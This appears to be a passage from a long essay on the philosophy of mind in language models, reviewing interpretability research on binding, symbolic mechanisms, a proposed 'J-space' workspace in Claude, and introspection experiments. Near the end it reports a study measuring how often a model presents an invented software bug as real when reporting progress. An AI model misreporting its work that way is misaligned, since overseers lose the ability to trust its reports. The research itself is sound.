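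Suppose that Ann's vector is (2, 1) and Bob's is (1, 3). If a network represented a debt between them by adding their vectors, it would get (3, 4) whether Ann owed Bob or Bob owed Ann. Munakata's 35-object network had the same problem with two objects at once.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product. Each role gets a vector too, and the network multiplies each filler by its role before adding:

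Ann owes Bob = Ann ⊗ debtor + Bob ⊗ creditor

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which produces a grid. (The relation "owes" could have a role of its own, but it is the same in both sentences, so I leave it out.) If the debtor role is (1, 1) and the creditor role is (1, −1), the grids are:

| Sentence | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
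| Ann owes Bob | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| Bob owes Ann | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

To find the debtor, the network multiplies each row by the debtor role, adds the products and halves the sum. The first grid gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is Ann's vector. The second gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, which is Bob's. This works for any two people, including pairs the network has never seen, because the two role vectors are at right angles.

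Each number in the first grid is the sum of something from Ann and something from Bob, so no single number belongs to Ann. Her part is still separable in the sense that one could subtract Ann ⊗ debtor and add Carl ⊗ debtor without affecting Bob. The main disadvantage is the size of the grid, which has 10,000 entries if each person takes 1,000 numbers and each role takes 10. A thought like "Carl believes that Ann owes Bob" uses the whole grid as a filler, so the grid must itself be multiplied by a role, which makes the result even larger.

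The other solution is to add a label. In the story where Ana puts the ball in the box and the shoe in the bag, the model could store:

ball + *b*₁, box + *b*₁, shoe + *b*₂, bag + *b*₂

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are binding vectors, which act as labels for which object goes with which container. The model finds the ball by finding the container with the matching label. Adding the labels takes no more numbers than representing the words alone, but the method works only because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each position. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would be the same as if the ball were in the bag. A shared label also wouldn't show whether Ann or Bob owes the money, so a debt would need different labels for the debtor and the creditor.

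### Swapping where people live

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use binding vectors. In their main task, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then has to name the city where one of them lives. Their formulas are

person's activation = person vector + *b*(*k*, person)

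country's activation = country vector + *b*(*k*, country)

where *k* says which pair the person or country belongs to.

Nobody can observe these binding vectors directly, but if the formulas are right, subtracting the average activation of the first country from that of the second leaves the difference between their binding vectors, because the particular countries average out. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the binding vectors and make the model place Alice in Bangkok. They then did the same for the people. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B's answers still agreed with the original text.

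| Labels swapped | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Doing both swaps restored the original answers. If the swaps had only damaged the activations, doing both should have been worse than doing one. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

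The labels also carried over to other tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance, then added labels from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes brought accuracy to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors. But labels from a task with longer attributes brought it to only 47%. The model seemed to use a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

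This is good evidence of recombination, since the same representation of France can be bound to Alice or to Bob. But the swaps only changed which person was paired with which country. Alice was always the person who lived somewhere, and France was always the country, so neither changed roles. A test with debts would be closer to Evans's constraint, because Ann can be either the debtor or the creditor.

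### Finding one pair among twenty

Two or three pairs are easy for a model to keep apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used up to 20 groups and found that models then rely on more than one kind of binding.

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and has to say what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the final position of the second run into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The output depends on what that activation contains:

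| What the activation contains | How the model uses it in the first text | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the relevant group in the list | Finds the second group | Jam |
| The person in the question | Finds what goes with Ann | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer | Finds "pie" | Pie |

The researchers call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism solves a problem with questions like "Who loves tea?" Attention runs only backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later. The model must first use "tea" to find a pointer to Tim, then use the pointer to retrieve his name.

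To check that this was a pointer rather than the answer itself, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text didn't mention. When they copied the activation at the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to refer to. When they copied it one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

The researchers found a similar mixture of mechanisms across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In their detailed results for a small Gemma model, the model relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of outputs, and many of the others were items from nearby groups. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using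 position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every item as equally likely.

Errors in the middle of a list don't violate the generality constraint, which concerns what someone can think, not how reliably they remember it. People also tend to remember the first and last items best. But the pattern of errors is evidence about format. The model confuses nearby positions more often than distant ones, much as infants confuse 8 dots with 12 more easily than with 16. Feng and Steinhardt found that models could tell two binding vectors apart only if they weren't too close together. So at least one of the labels seems to work more like a mark on a scale than a name, although models use it to build combinations that we would express in sentences.

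### From Dallas to Sacramento

Binding lets a model keep new facts apart. Thought also combines facts to reach conclusions, and Lindsey and colleagues studied a simple case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could have learned to output "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" occur together.

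The attribution graph had two routes from Dallas to Austin. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The other was more direct. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the text still mentioned Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this. The model must have been able to combine its representation of "capital" with a state other than the one it had derived.

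Some substitutions with places that weren't US states also worked, but they needed stronger changes. The researchers suggest that these places fitted less naturally into the computation. If so, the role of "the place whose capital I need" depends partly on what usually fills it, whereas the debtor role in the tensor product is the same whoever the debtor is. The researchers also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example is a favourable one.

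All of this happens before the model starts writing its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can instead write "Dallas is in Texas", then read that sentence and write "The capital of Texas is Austin". Each step requires looking up only one fact, and the text links them. This kind of reasoning is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can combine the two facts in its activations.

A model might write "Bob owes Ann" because it has represented the debt, or because it has copied a sentence pattern and switched the names. To distinguish these, a researcher could swap the roles in the model's activations before it writes anything, then ask it who should pay. If the answer changes, the model used the arrangement in its activations. If the answer changes only when the researcher edits the written sentence, the combination may exist only in the text.

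### Turning words into variables

Facts about Texas occur many times in a model's training data. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can apply a structure to arbitrary words. Llama3-70B was given problems such as "lamp tree lamp, fish coin fish, door milk". The next word should be "door", because the first two groups follow the pattern ABA. If the first two groups were "lamp tree tree, fish coin coin", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "milk". The model got 95% of the problems right.

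In each layer, a transformer has many attention heads, which look for different things in the earlier text. The researchers identified three kinds that contribute to the solution:

1. Symbol abstraction heads compare the third word in a group with the previous two. Finding "lamp" again in the first place, they label the third word A.
2. Symbolic induction heads use these labels to predict that another A should come next.
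3. Retrieval heads find the word that is A in the unfinished group, "door".

The first kind of head is the most interesting here because it mainly passes on where the matching word was, rather than which word it was. To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "lamp tree lamp" (ABA) and "tree lamp lamp" (ABB), where the third word is the same but is labelled A in one and B in the other. Copying the heads' output from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt pushed the model towards the ABB answer. The third word couldn't have caused this, because it was the same in both prompts.

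Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect. But the labels weren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head kept some information about the particular words, which might help explain why models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

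Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out what produces such labels. They averaged the activations at the third word for each pattern, subtracted the average for one pattern and added the average for the other. They then measured the flip rate, or how often the network gave the answer the other pattern required.

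Variety in the training data mattered most. The flip rate rose from near 0% with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it rose from 5% with two patterns to learn to 95% with ten. Some networks trained on less varied data developed the labels only long after they had learned to solve the task.

The most useful comparison for interpreting other models' successes varied how many words always had the same role in training. If "lamp" is always A, a network can learn that instead of comparing words. In one series of networks, the flip rate fell from 98% when no words had fixed roles to near 0% when all did, although accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed near its maximum. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 also failed when Li and Webb reversed the fixed roles, as we would expect if they had learned about particular words. But networks with larger vocabularies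 passed this test even when every word had a fixed role in training. A low flip rate may therefore not always mean that a network has failed to learn the pattern.

Li and Webb also found a flip rate of 100% in a network without attention, so the labels don't depend on the transformer's design. However, their transformers applied the pattern to new words differently from Llama, and it is unclear how the network without attention implements its labels.

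### A separate symbol for "same"

Before anyone found these heads in language models, researchers had used patterns like ABA and ABB to argue that seven-month-old infants have symbols. Hochmann's (X X) schema suggests a more modest interpretation, in which infants represent ABB just by repeating a variable. Llama may do this too. Its symbol abstraction heads compare words to detect sameness, but their output is "this is A" or "this is B". The experiment did not require the model to represent sameness itself and apply it to something else.

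Relational matching does seem to require this. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) tested it with vision transformers, which process images. In the simpler task, the network had to determine whether two objects had the same shape and colour. In the harder one, it received two pairs of objects and had to determine whether both pairs were "same" or both "different".

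The researchers trained several networks on each task. Two pretrained networks, CLIP and DINOv2, got at least 97% right on new images in both tasks. In CLIP's early layers, attention stayed mostly within each object. In later layers, it moved to the other object in the pair and then, in the harder task, to the other pair. We would expect this order if the network judged each pair before comparing the judgments. Other networks, including one trained from scratch on the simpler task, showed no clear transition of this kind.

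The early layers also represented shape and colour separately enough for the researchers to change one without affecting the other. In the simpler task, they took two objects that differed only in colour and gave both the same artificial colour vector. A network that could compare any two colours would then answer "same". This network usually did when the artificial vector was the sum of real colour vectors, and sometimes when it was a mixture of them, but not when it was random. So the network could compare colours it had never seen, but only if they were built from colours it had seen.

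Lepori and colleagues conclude that vision transformers can sometimes learn to represent abstract visual relations. Accuracy at relational matching alone is weaker evidence of this in these networks than in children, because the networks had extensive training on the task. A network could also measure how much the objects in each pair differ and check whether both amounts are close to zero, much as animals match arrays of pictures by how varied they are. Such a network would have a state that distinguishes "same" from "different", but that state might be useful only for matching pairs.

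The closest result in language models may be the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced "opposite" with "synonym". But neither that experiment nor those on patterns and images isolates a direction for "same" and shows that it combines with "not" and "all".

A researcher could test this by writing stories about two balls, with the balls the same colour in half of the stories, and using the model's activations to find a candidate direction for "same". She would then shift the activation for two red balls towards "different" and give the model one of three instructions.

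| Instruction | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clap if the balls are the same | Claps | Doesn't clap |
| Clap if the balls are not the same | Doesn't clap | Claps |
| Clap if all five balls are the same | Claps | Doesn't clap |

A direction that only made clapping less likely would give the wrong result for the second instruction. The third instruction needs a story with five red balls, but the researcher would use the direction she found with pairs, so a schema with exactly two places would have no obvious way to pass. She could also repeat the test with cups or words, to check that the direction isn't specific to the colours of balls.

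### What failures of systematicity show

Woydt and colleagues argue that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity. They mainly criticise a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a small transformer on thousands of miniature languages. In each one, made-up words stood for colours or for operations such as repeating a colour three times. The network saw some examples and had to translate new phrases into sequences of colours. Lake and Baroni reported that it generalised about as systematically as people did.

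Woydt and colleagues found that the test was less novel than it seemed. If we ignore which made-up word stood for which colour or operation, 179 of 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training. They also ran the network ten times on each phrase, and in its three worst languages it got only 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst of these, it often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice", though the only example of "twice" also contained "thrice". In another language, it interpreted phrases with the same structure differently depending on which colour words they contained.

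The last failure is the most damaging, because systematicity means treating phrases with the same structure alike. But these were some of the network's worst results, and some of the phrases were ambiguous. The results also come from one small network, so they can't support a conclusion about all neural networks, especially much larger ones trained on far more varied text. They also concern output, and a network might represent a phrase correctly but write the wrong answer, or reach the right answer by a shortcut.

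Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would still hold even if a particular network made no mistakes. They never denied that a network could be systematic, but they objected that nothing about networks guarantees it, so a theory that relies on networks alone can't explain why minds always are. Li and Webb's results partly support this, because the same architecture developed reusable labels with some training data and not with others. But with varied enough data, the labels appeared reliably, even in a network without attention. Woydt and colleagues accept that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Li and Webb used simple patterns, which cover far less than people can think about, but their results suggest that what a system learns from might explain systematicity better than how it is built.

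### Whether recombination requires a language-like format

Some philosophers would instead take successes at systematic recombination as a sign that models may have learned a language of thought, with symbols and rules like those of a formal language. The other form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would then apply, in which the network only implements the symbols.

In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) argues that this doesn't follow. Role-filler independence is absolute in a classical symbol system, but in networks it seems to come in degrees, because the directions they use for roles don't always work like separate slots. Millière accepts that networks can have representations with real parts, but warns that if any structure with parts counted as a language of thought, the hypothesis would become trivial.

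The results for language models fit this description. Llama's labels keep traces of the words they apply to, some places fit Claude's "state" role more easily than others, and nearby positions in a list blur together. Real microchips are also made of noisy parts, but they remove the noise at each step, so a slightly weak 1 still counts as exactly 1. To argue that language models are imperfect implementations of a classical system, we would need evidence that they do something similar, so that small differences in their labels stop mattering to later layers.

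In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) separates the question of whether a representation is language-like from the question of whether the system is digital, meaning that it computes with discrete symbols as a computer does. People in this dispute tend to combine the two. For Piccinini, language-like representation requires at least parts that act as subject and predicate, ways to join them into something like a simple sentence, and ways to join simple sentences into complex ones. He argues that human brains have some language-like representations but don't process them digitally.

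Piccinini's argument depends on evidence about nervous systems, so it doesn't show what language models do, but the distinction matters for them too. The tensor product for "Ann owes Bob" can have the structure of a sentence even though its numbers vary continuously and no place in the grid belongs to Ann alone. If a model binds a person to a country, or a state to its capital, that is some evidence that it meets the first two of Piccinini's requirements. To meet the third, it would have to use a whole represented sentence as part of another, as in "It is not the case that Ann owes Bob". If changing who owes whom in the activations also changed what the model treated as incompatible with the negated sentence, that would be much better evidence of a propositional format than swapping the names alone.

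## Whether a representation is available to the whole model

A model might represent the debt between Ann and Bob with separate, reusable parts and still be able to use that representation for only one thing, such as choosing the next name. In one sense, a content is explicit if it has a separable vehicle of its own. In a second sense, which would exclude this case, it must also be available to many different processes, usually including those that produce reports. If an infant has a separate record of a hidden box, but the record affects only where the infant looks, it is explicit only in the first sense. Kirsh's test, ease of use, doesn't settle whether a representation is widely available, because one process might use it very easily while no other can use it at all.

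In *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (1999), Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner connected how explicit knowledge is to whether a person can report it. On their account, knowing that there is a box behind the screen involves a property (being a box), something that has the property (whatever is behind the screen), the fact that it really has that property, and a person who knows this. A mind can represent some of these and leave the others implicit. For example, if the word "butter" flashes up too briefly for you to notice it, you may represent butter without representing that the word on the screen was "butter". That could make you quicker to recognise "bread", but it wouldn't help you say what you had seen. To report something as your own knowledge, you would also have to represent that you know it. An infant's representation of a hidden box could therefore be explicit to several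 extents, and we can't determine which from looking times alone.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, is about which processes can use a representation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version they helped to develop for the brain. Specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, mostly work in isolation. The workspace selects a little of what they produce and broadcasts it to all of them. We can then hold this information in mind and reason with it. We can also talk about it, because the processes behind speech receive it too. Dehaene and Naccache think information enters the workspace in a sudden step they call ignition. When a stimulus is at the threshold of awareness, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself or quickly dies away.

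### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with reportability. For every token in the model's vocabulary, they looked for the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text.

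A small change to an activation at one position affects the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. As long as the change is small, the effect is roughly proportional to it, and a grid of numbers called a Jacobian records the proportions. The researchers averaged these grids over many positions in 1,000 prompts. For layer *ℓ*,

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*), for *t*′ at or after *t*

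The model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token. Multiplying *W* by *J*(*ℓ*) therefore gives one direction per token, which the researchers call a J-lens vector. The further an activation lies along the vector for "box", the more it pushes the model towards outputting "box", on average. The logit lens that Wendler and colleagues used on Llama-2 is the special case that leaves out *J*(*ℓ*), treating every layer as if it encoded information the way the final layer does.

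The averaging matters because, in any one prompt, an activation might make "box" more likely for reasons specific to that prompt. Over 1,000 prompts, these effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model more likely to say "box".

There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough J-lens vectors could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that can be produced by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. They split each activation into the part that such a combination can match and the rest. The first part never explained more than 10% of the variation in activations. The same units carry both parts, so the first part isn't a separate region of the network.

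The J-space also has little content in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly contains the token the model is about to write. In the layers between, the strongest J-lens vectors often correspond to things that appear in neither the prompt nor the next word, such as a step in a calculation.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To find out whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers swapped them. Suppose an activation is (3, 0.5, 7), where the first number is the amount of "spider" and the second is the amount of "ant". The swap makes it (0.5, 3, 7) and leaves everything else alone. (Real J-lens vectors aren't at right angles, so the researchers first have to solve for the two amounts.)

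The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the vector for "spider" was swapped for the one for "ant", it answered "6". Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new step 70% of the time, compared with 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that later layers computed the new answer, rather than the vector for "ant" already including some "6".

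The same vector can also serve several purposes. When the researchers swapped France's vector for China's, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to different prompts. They tried 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 worked. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, so the evidence for wide availability is much stronger for some contents than others.

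These experiments resemble the one that replaced Texas with California, but Gurnee and colleagues added a comparison. They measured each concept's vector without the J-lens, by averaging activations from prompts about that concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each part separately. The table shows how often the swaps worked. For reports, such as naming a sport the model had been told to think of, a swap worked if the new item became one of the five most likely answers. For questions with an intermediate step, the new answer had to become the most likely one.

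| What the researchers swapped | Reports | Questions with an intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space explained only 6–7% of the variation in the vectors for the reports and 10–15% for the questions, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the part outside acted mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The result for reports is partly a consequence of the method, which selects directions for their effect on words. The result for intermediate steps is more informative, because the model never had to say "spider".

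### Breaking a line without knowing its length

Some representations should also stay outside a workspace. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the length of each line so that it can start a new one at the right point. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 such a passage with three different instructions. They then changed any number in the forties in the J-space to one in the sixties, at every position.

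| Instruction | Numbers among the strongest J-lens vectors | Normal response | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | The same |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the line's length | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

The other ten passages gave much the same results. So the model can use a line's length without having it in the J-space, and puts it there when a question requires it.

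In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summaries and analogies also fell sharply. But the model could still judge whether a text was positive, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably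 because it could reread the intermediate results instead of keeping them in the J-space.

### A workspace or just a useful set of vectors

Anthropic published the study with invited commentaries. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

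They find the evidence for the first claim strong but aren't convinced of the second. The J-lens selects vectors that have large effects on later words, so we should expect them to be unusually influential. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little in common besides their influence on later words.

Some evidence suggests shared mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that best copy J-lens vectors between positions. Disabling these heads reduced how often the model could report a concept the researchers had inserted from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it. Butlin and colleagues reply that the researchers chose the heads by their average performance, so each might copy only a fragment of the J-space.

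Limited capacity would be another sign of a single stream. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, but many of them correspond to aspects of the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. This limit differs from that of human working memory, even if the numbers seem close, because a transformer can attend again to a word that has left the J-space, while a person can't do the same with a word they have lost track of.

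Gurnee and colleagues don't claim the third, strongest version. They haven't found separate modules, and the broadcast happens in one pass through the layers, whereas in the brain it depends on loops that keep activity going. They also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space. The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token, and the researchers can't interpret some of its output. It also doesn't reveal binding, so for Ana's story it might list "ball", "box", "shoe" and "bag" without showing which object is in which container.

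Other researchers can't run these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, wrote another of the invited commentaries and replicated some of the findings on an open model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space picks out something significant, whether or not it resembles a workspace, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after seeing the results. *JLence* reimplements the method for four open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Its numerical checks are good evidence that the code calculates the J-lens correctly, but they can't confirm the interpretation.

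### Asking a model whether it notices a thought

A model's answers about itself are hard to interpret because it was trained on so many descriptions of people's thoughts. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this with concept injection. He added the vector for a known concept to the model's activations, then asked the model whether it noticed anything. If the model names the concept, which appears nowhere in the text, the injection probably caused the answer. According to one summary of the paper, the strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

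That rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is how often a model claims to notice an injected concept when there was none. A model that always claimed to notice one would never miss an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. So models seem to detect injections, though unreliably. The effect was strongest when the model was acting as the assistant it had learned to be in later training.

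Detecting an injection and identifying the injected concept are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly.

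Gurnee and colleagues found a similar default. When they started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely completion was "elephant", and "elephant" was already among the strongest J-lens vectors while the model processed the question. If they added the vector for "lightning" at that point, the model reported lightning instead. Injecting other J-lens vectors also produced correct reports in most trials. Injecting the part of a concept outside the J-space rarely did, even at several times the strength, so success depended on more than how much the injection disturbed the activation.

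One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the original study confuses introspection with detecting an outside signal. The objection is reasonable, especially if models can't identify what they detected. It is weaker when a model names the concept correctly, but even then, the concept wasn't part of the model's own reasoning. A model might detect an unusual activation and still be unable to report the ordinary ones it uses to track Ana's ball.

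### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Telling a model to think about something avoids this problem, because the model has to produce the representation itself. Lindsey told models to think about a concept while writing about something else and found the instruction changed their activations.

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine this in more detail. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the strongest J-lens vector in a range of layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the vectors included "nine" in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. The model copied the sentence without mentioning either number.

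These representations aren't just traces of the words the model is copying, and "seven" isn't in the instruction either. But the instruction was still in the input, so the experiment doesn't test whether the representations would persist without it.

The model's control was also imperfect. When the researchers told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they gave no instruction. When they told it more strictly *not* to think about something, the word "damn" often appeared as well. It was among the five strongest J-lens vectors at some point in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant. It never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. This could mean that the model represents its own failure, which would be closer to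 what Dienes and Perner require for reporting knowledge as one's own. Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about this because they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes the word to appear.

### Two kinds of representation or a range

The J-space might contain a different kind of representation, or just the strongest ones. If only strength mattered, as in Munakata's account of looking and reaching, reporting a line's length would require a stronger version of the record that the model uses to break the line. We should then find a weak version of that record when the model only has to continue the text, but the numbers were missing from the strongest J-lens vectors and changing them made no difference. This suggests that the model has a separate record for breaking lines, although the J-lens may have missed a weak or unusual version of the record the model uses for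 reporting.

The experiment with Spanish is less decisive than it looks, because the researchers swapped the languages only at the positions of the question and the model could still attend to the unaltered passage. The model may have used the same kind of representation for both tasks but read it from different positions.

The split vectors are also evidence against the idea that a representation's strength makes it available to the whole model, at least if we measure strength by size. The part of a concept's vector outside the J-space was much larger than the part inside it, but had less effect on reports and reasoning.

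However, the J-space has no sharp boundary. Its size depends on how many vectors the researchers allow, and they used different limits in different experiments. Swaps were also more likely to work if the original concept was strongly present. So the evidence suggests that representations can play two roles in a model, and that many play the second only partly.

Ignition would be better evidence of a sharp division. To look for it, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were usually close to one country or the other and switched between them abruptly. This happened in the whole activation, not just the J-space, though the J-space developed the sharp switch slightly sooner. The experiment also shows a switch between two contents,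 which isn't the same as one content suddenly becoming available. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model an image at different levels of contrast. If the image's content appeared suddenly in the J-space while earlier layers responded gradually, that would be closer to ignition in the brain.

Even a sharp division between representations that are available to the whole model and those that aren't wouldn't have to match the division between thought and perception. While you look at a red ball, you can report its colour and reason about it, so your perception of the ball is in the workspace too. Similarly, the J-space contained face-related words when a model received a picture of a face. We expect thoughts to be available to many processes, but this availability doesn't show that a representation can be held without its stimulus.

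Dehaene and Naccache report that people seem to need awareness to learn an association between two things separated by a second or two. Lindsey suggested an equivalent test for Claude, in which "violin" at the start of a sequence always means "river" at the end, with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting "river" when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps connect distant events. But the model could still attend to "violin" throughout, so it may have needed the J-space to find the word again rather than to keep it in mind.

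### Whether thoughts have to be sayable

Infants and hummingbirds can't say anything, so if they think, thoughts don't have to be sayable. People can think in images they struggle to describe. The J-space consists of sayable contents because of how the researchers looked for it, but they also consider why models might favour such contents regardless of the search method.

A language model can only act by producing tokens, and most of its input is text, so a shared code based on words would save it a lot of translation. Gurnee and colleagues predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace. They found a J-space in a model before its training as an assistant, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce one. But Macar and colleagues think the ability to detect injected concepts comes largely from later training. A model can apparently have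 representations it can use in both speech and reasoning before it can report on itself well.

A product of training can still be important to how a model reasons. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during various tasks and trained it to write ethical reflections when asked. They then tested it, without asking for reflection, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without the extra training. Changing what a model would say if interrupted can therefore change how it behaves without interruption. This suggests that in language models, being sayable may be a useful sign that a representation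 is widely available, even if it isn't part of what makes something a thought.

Presence in the J-space would be an unreliable sign of wide availability if models also had widely available contents that no word expresses. The failures with number words might be examples, since the model could be calculating with small numbers in a form that the J-lens can't read. The ball's exact distance from the lid in a photograph would make a better test, because no single word expresses it. A researcher could find the direction that represents this distance, then change the represented distance while keeping the J-space fixed. If the model then changed its answers about whether the lid will close, whether Ana can reach the ball and whether a second ball would fit on top, it would have a representation that it could use for many purposes but wasn't ready to put into words.
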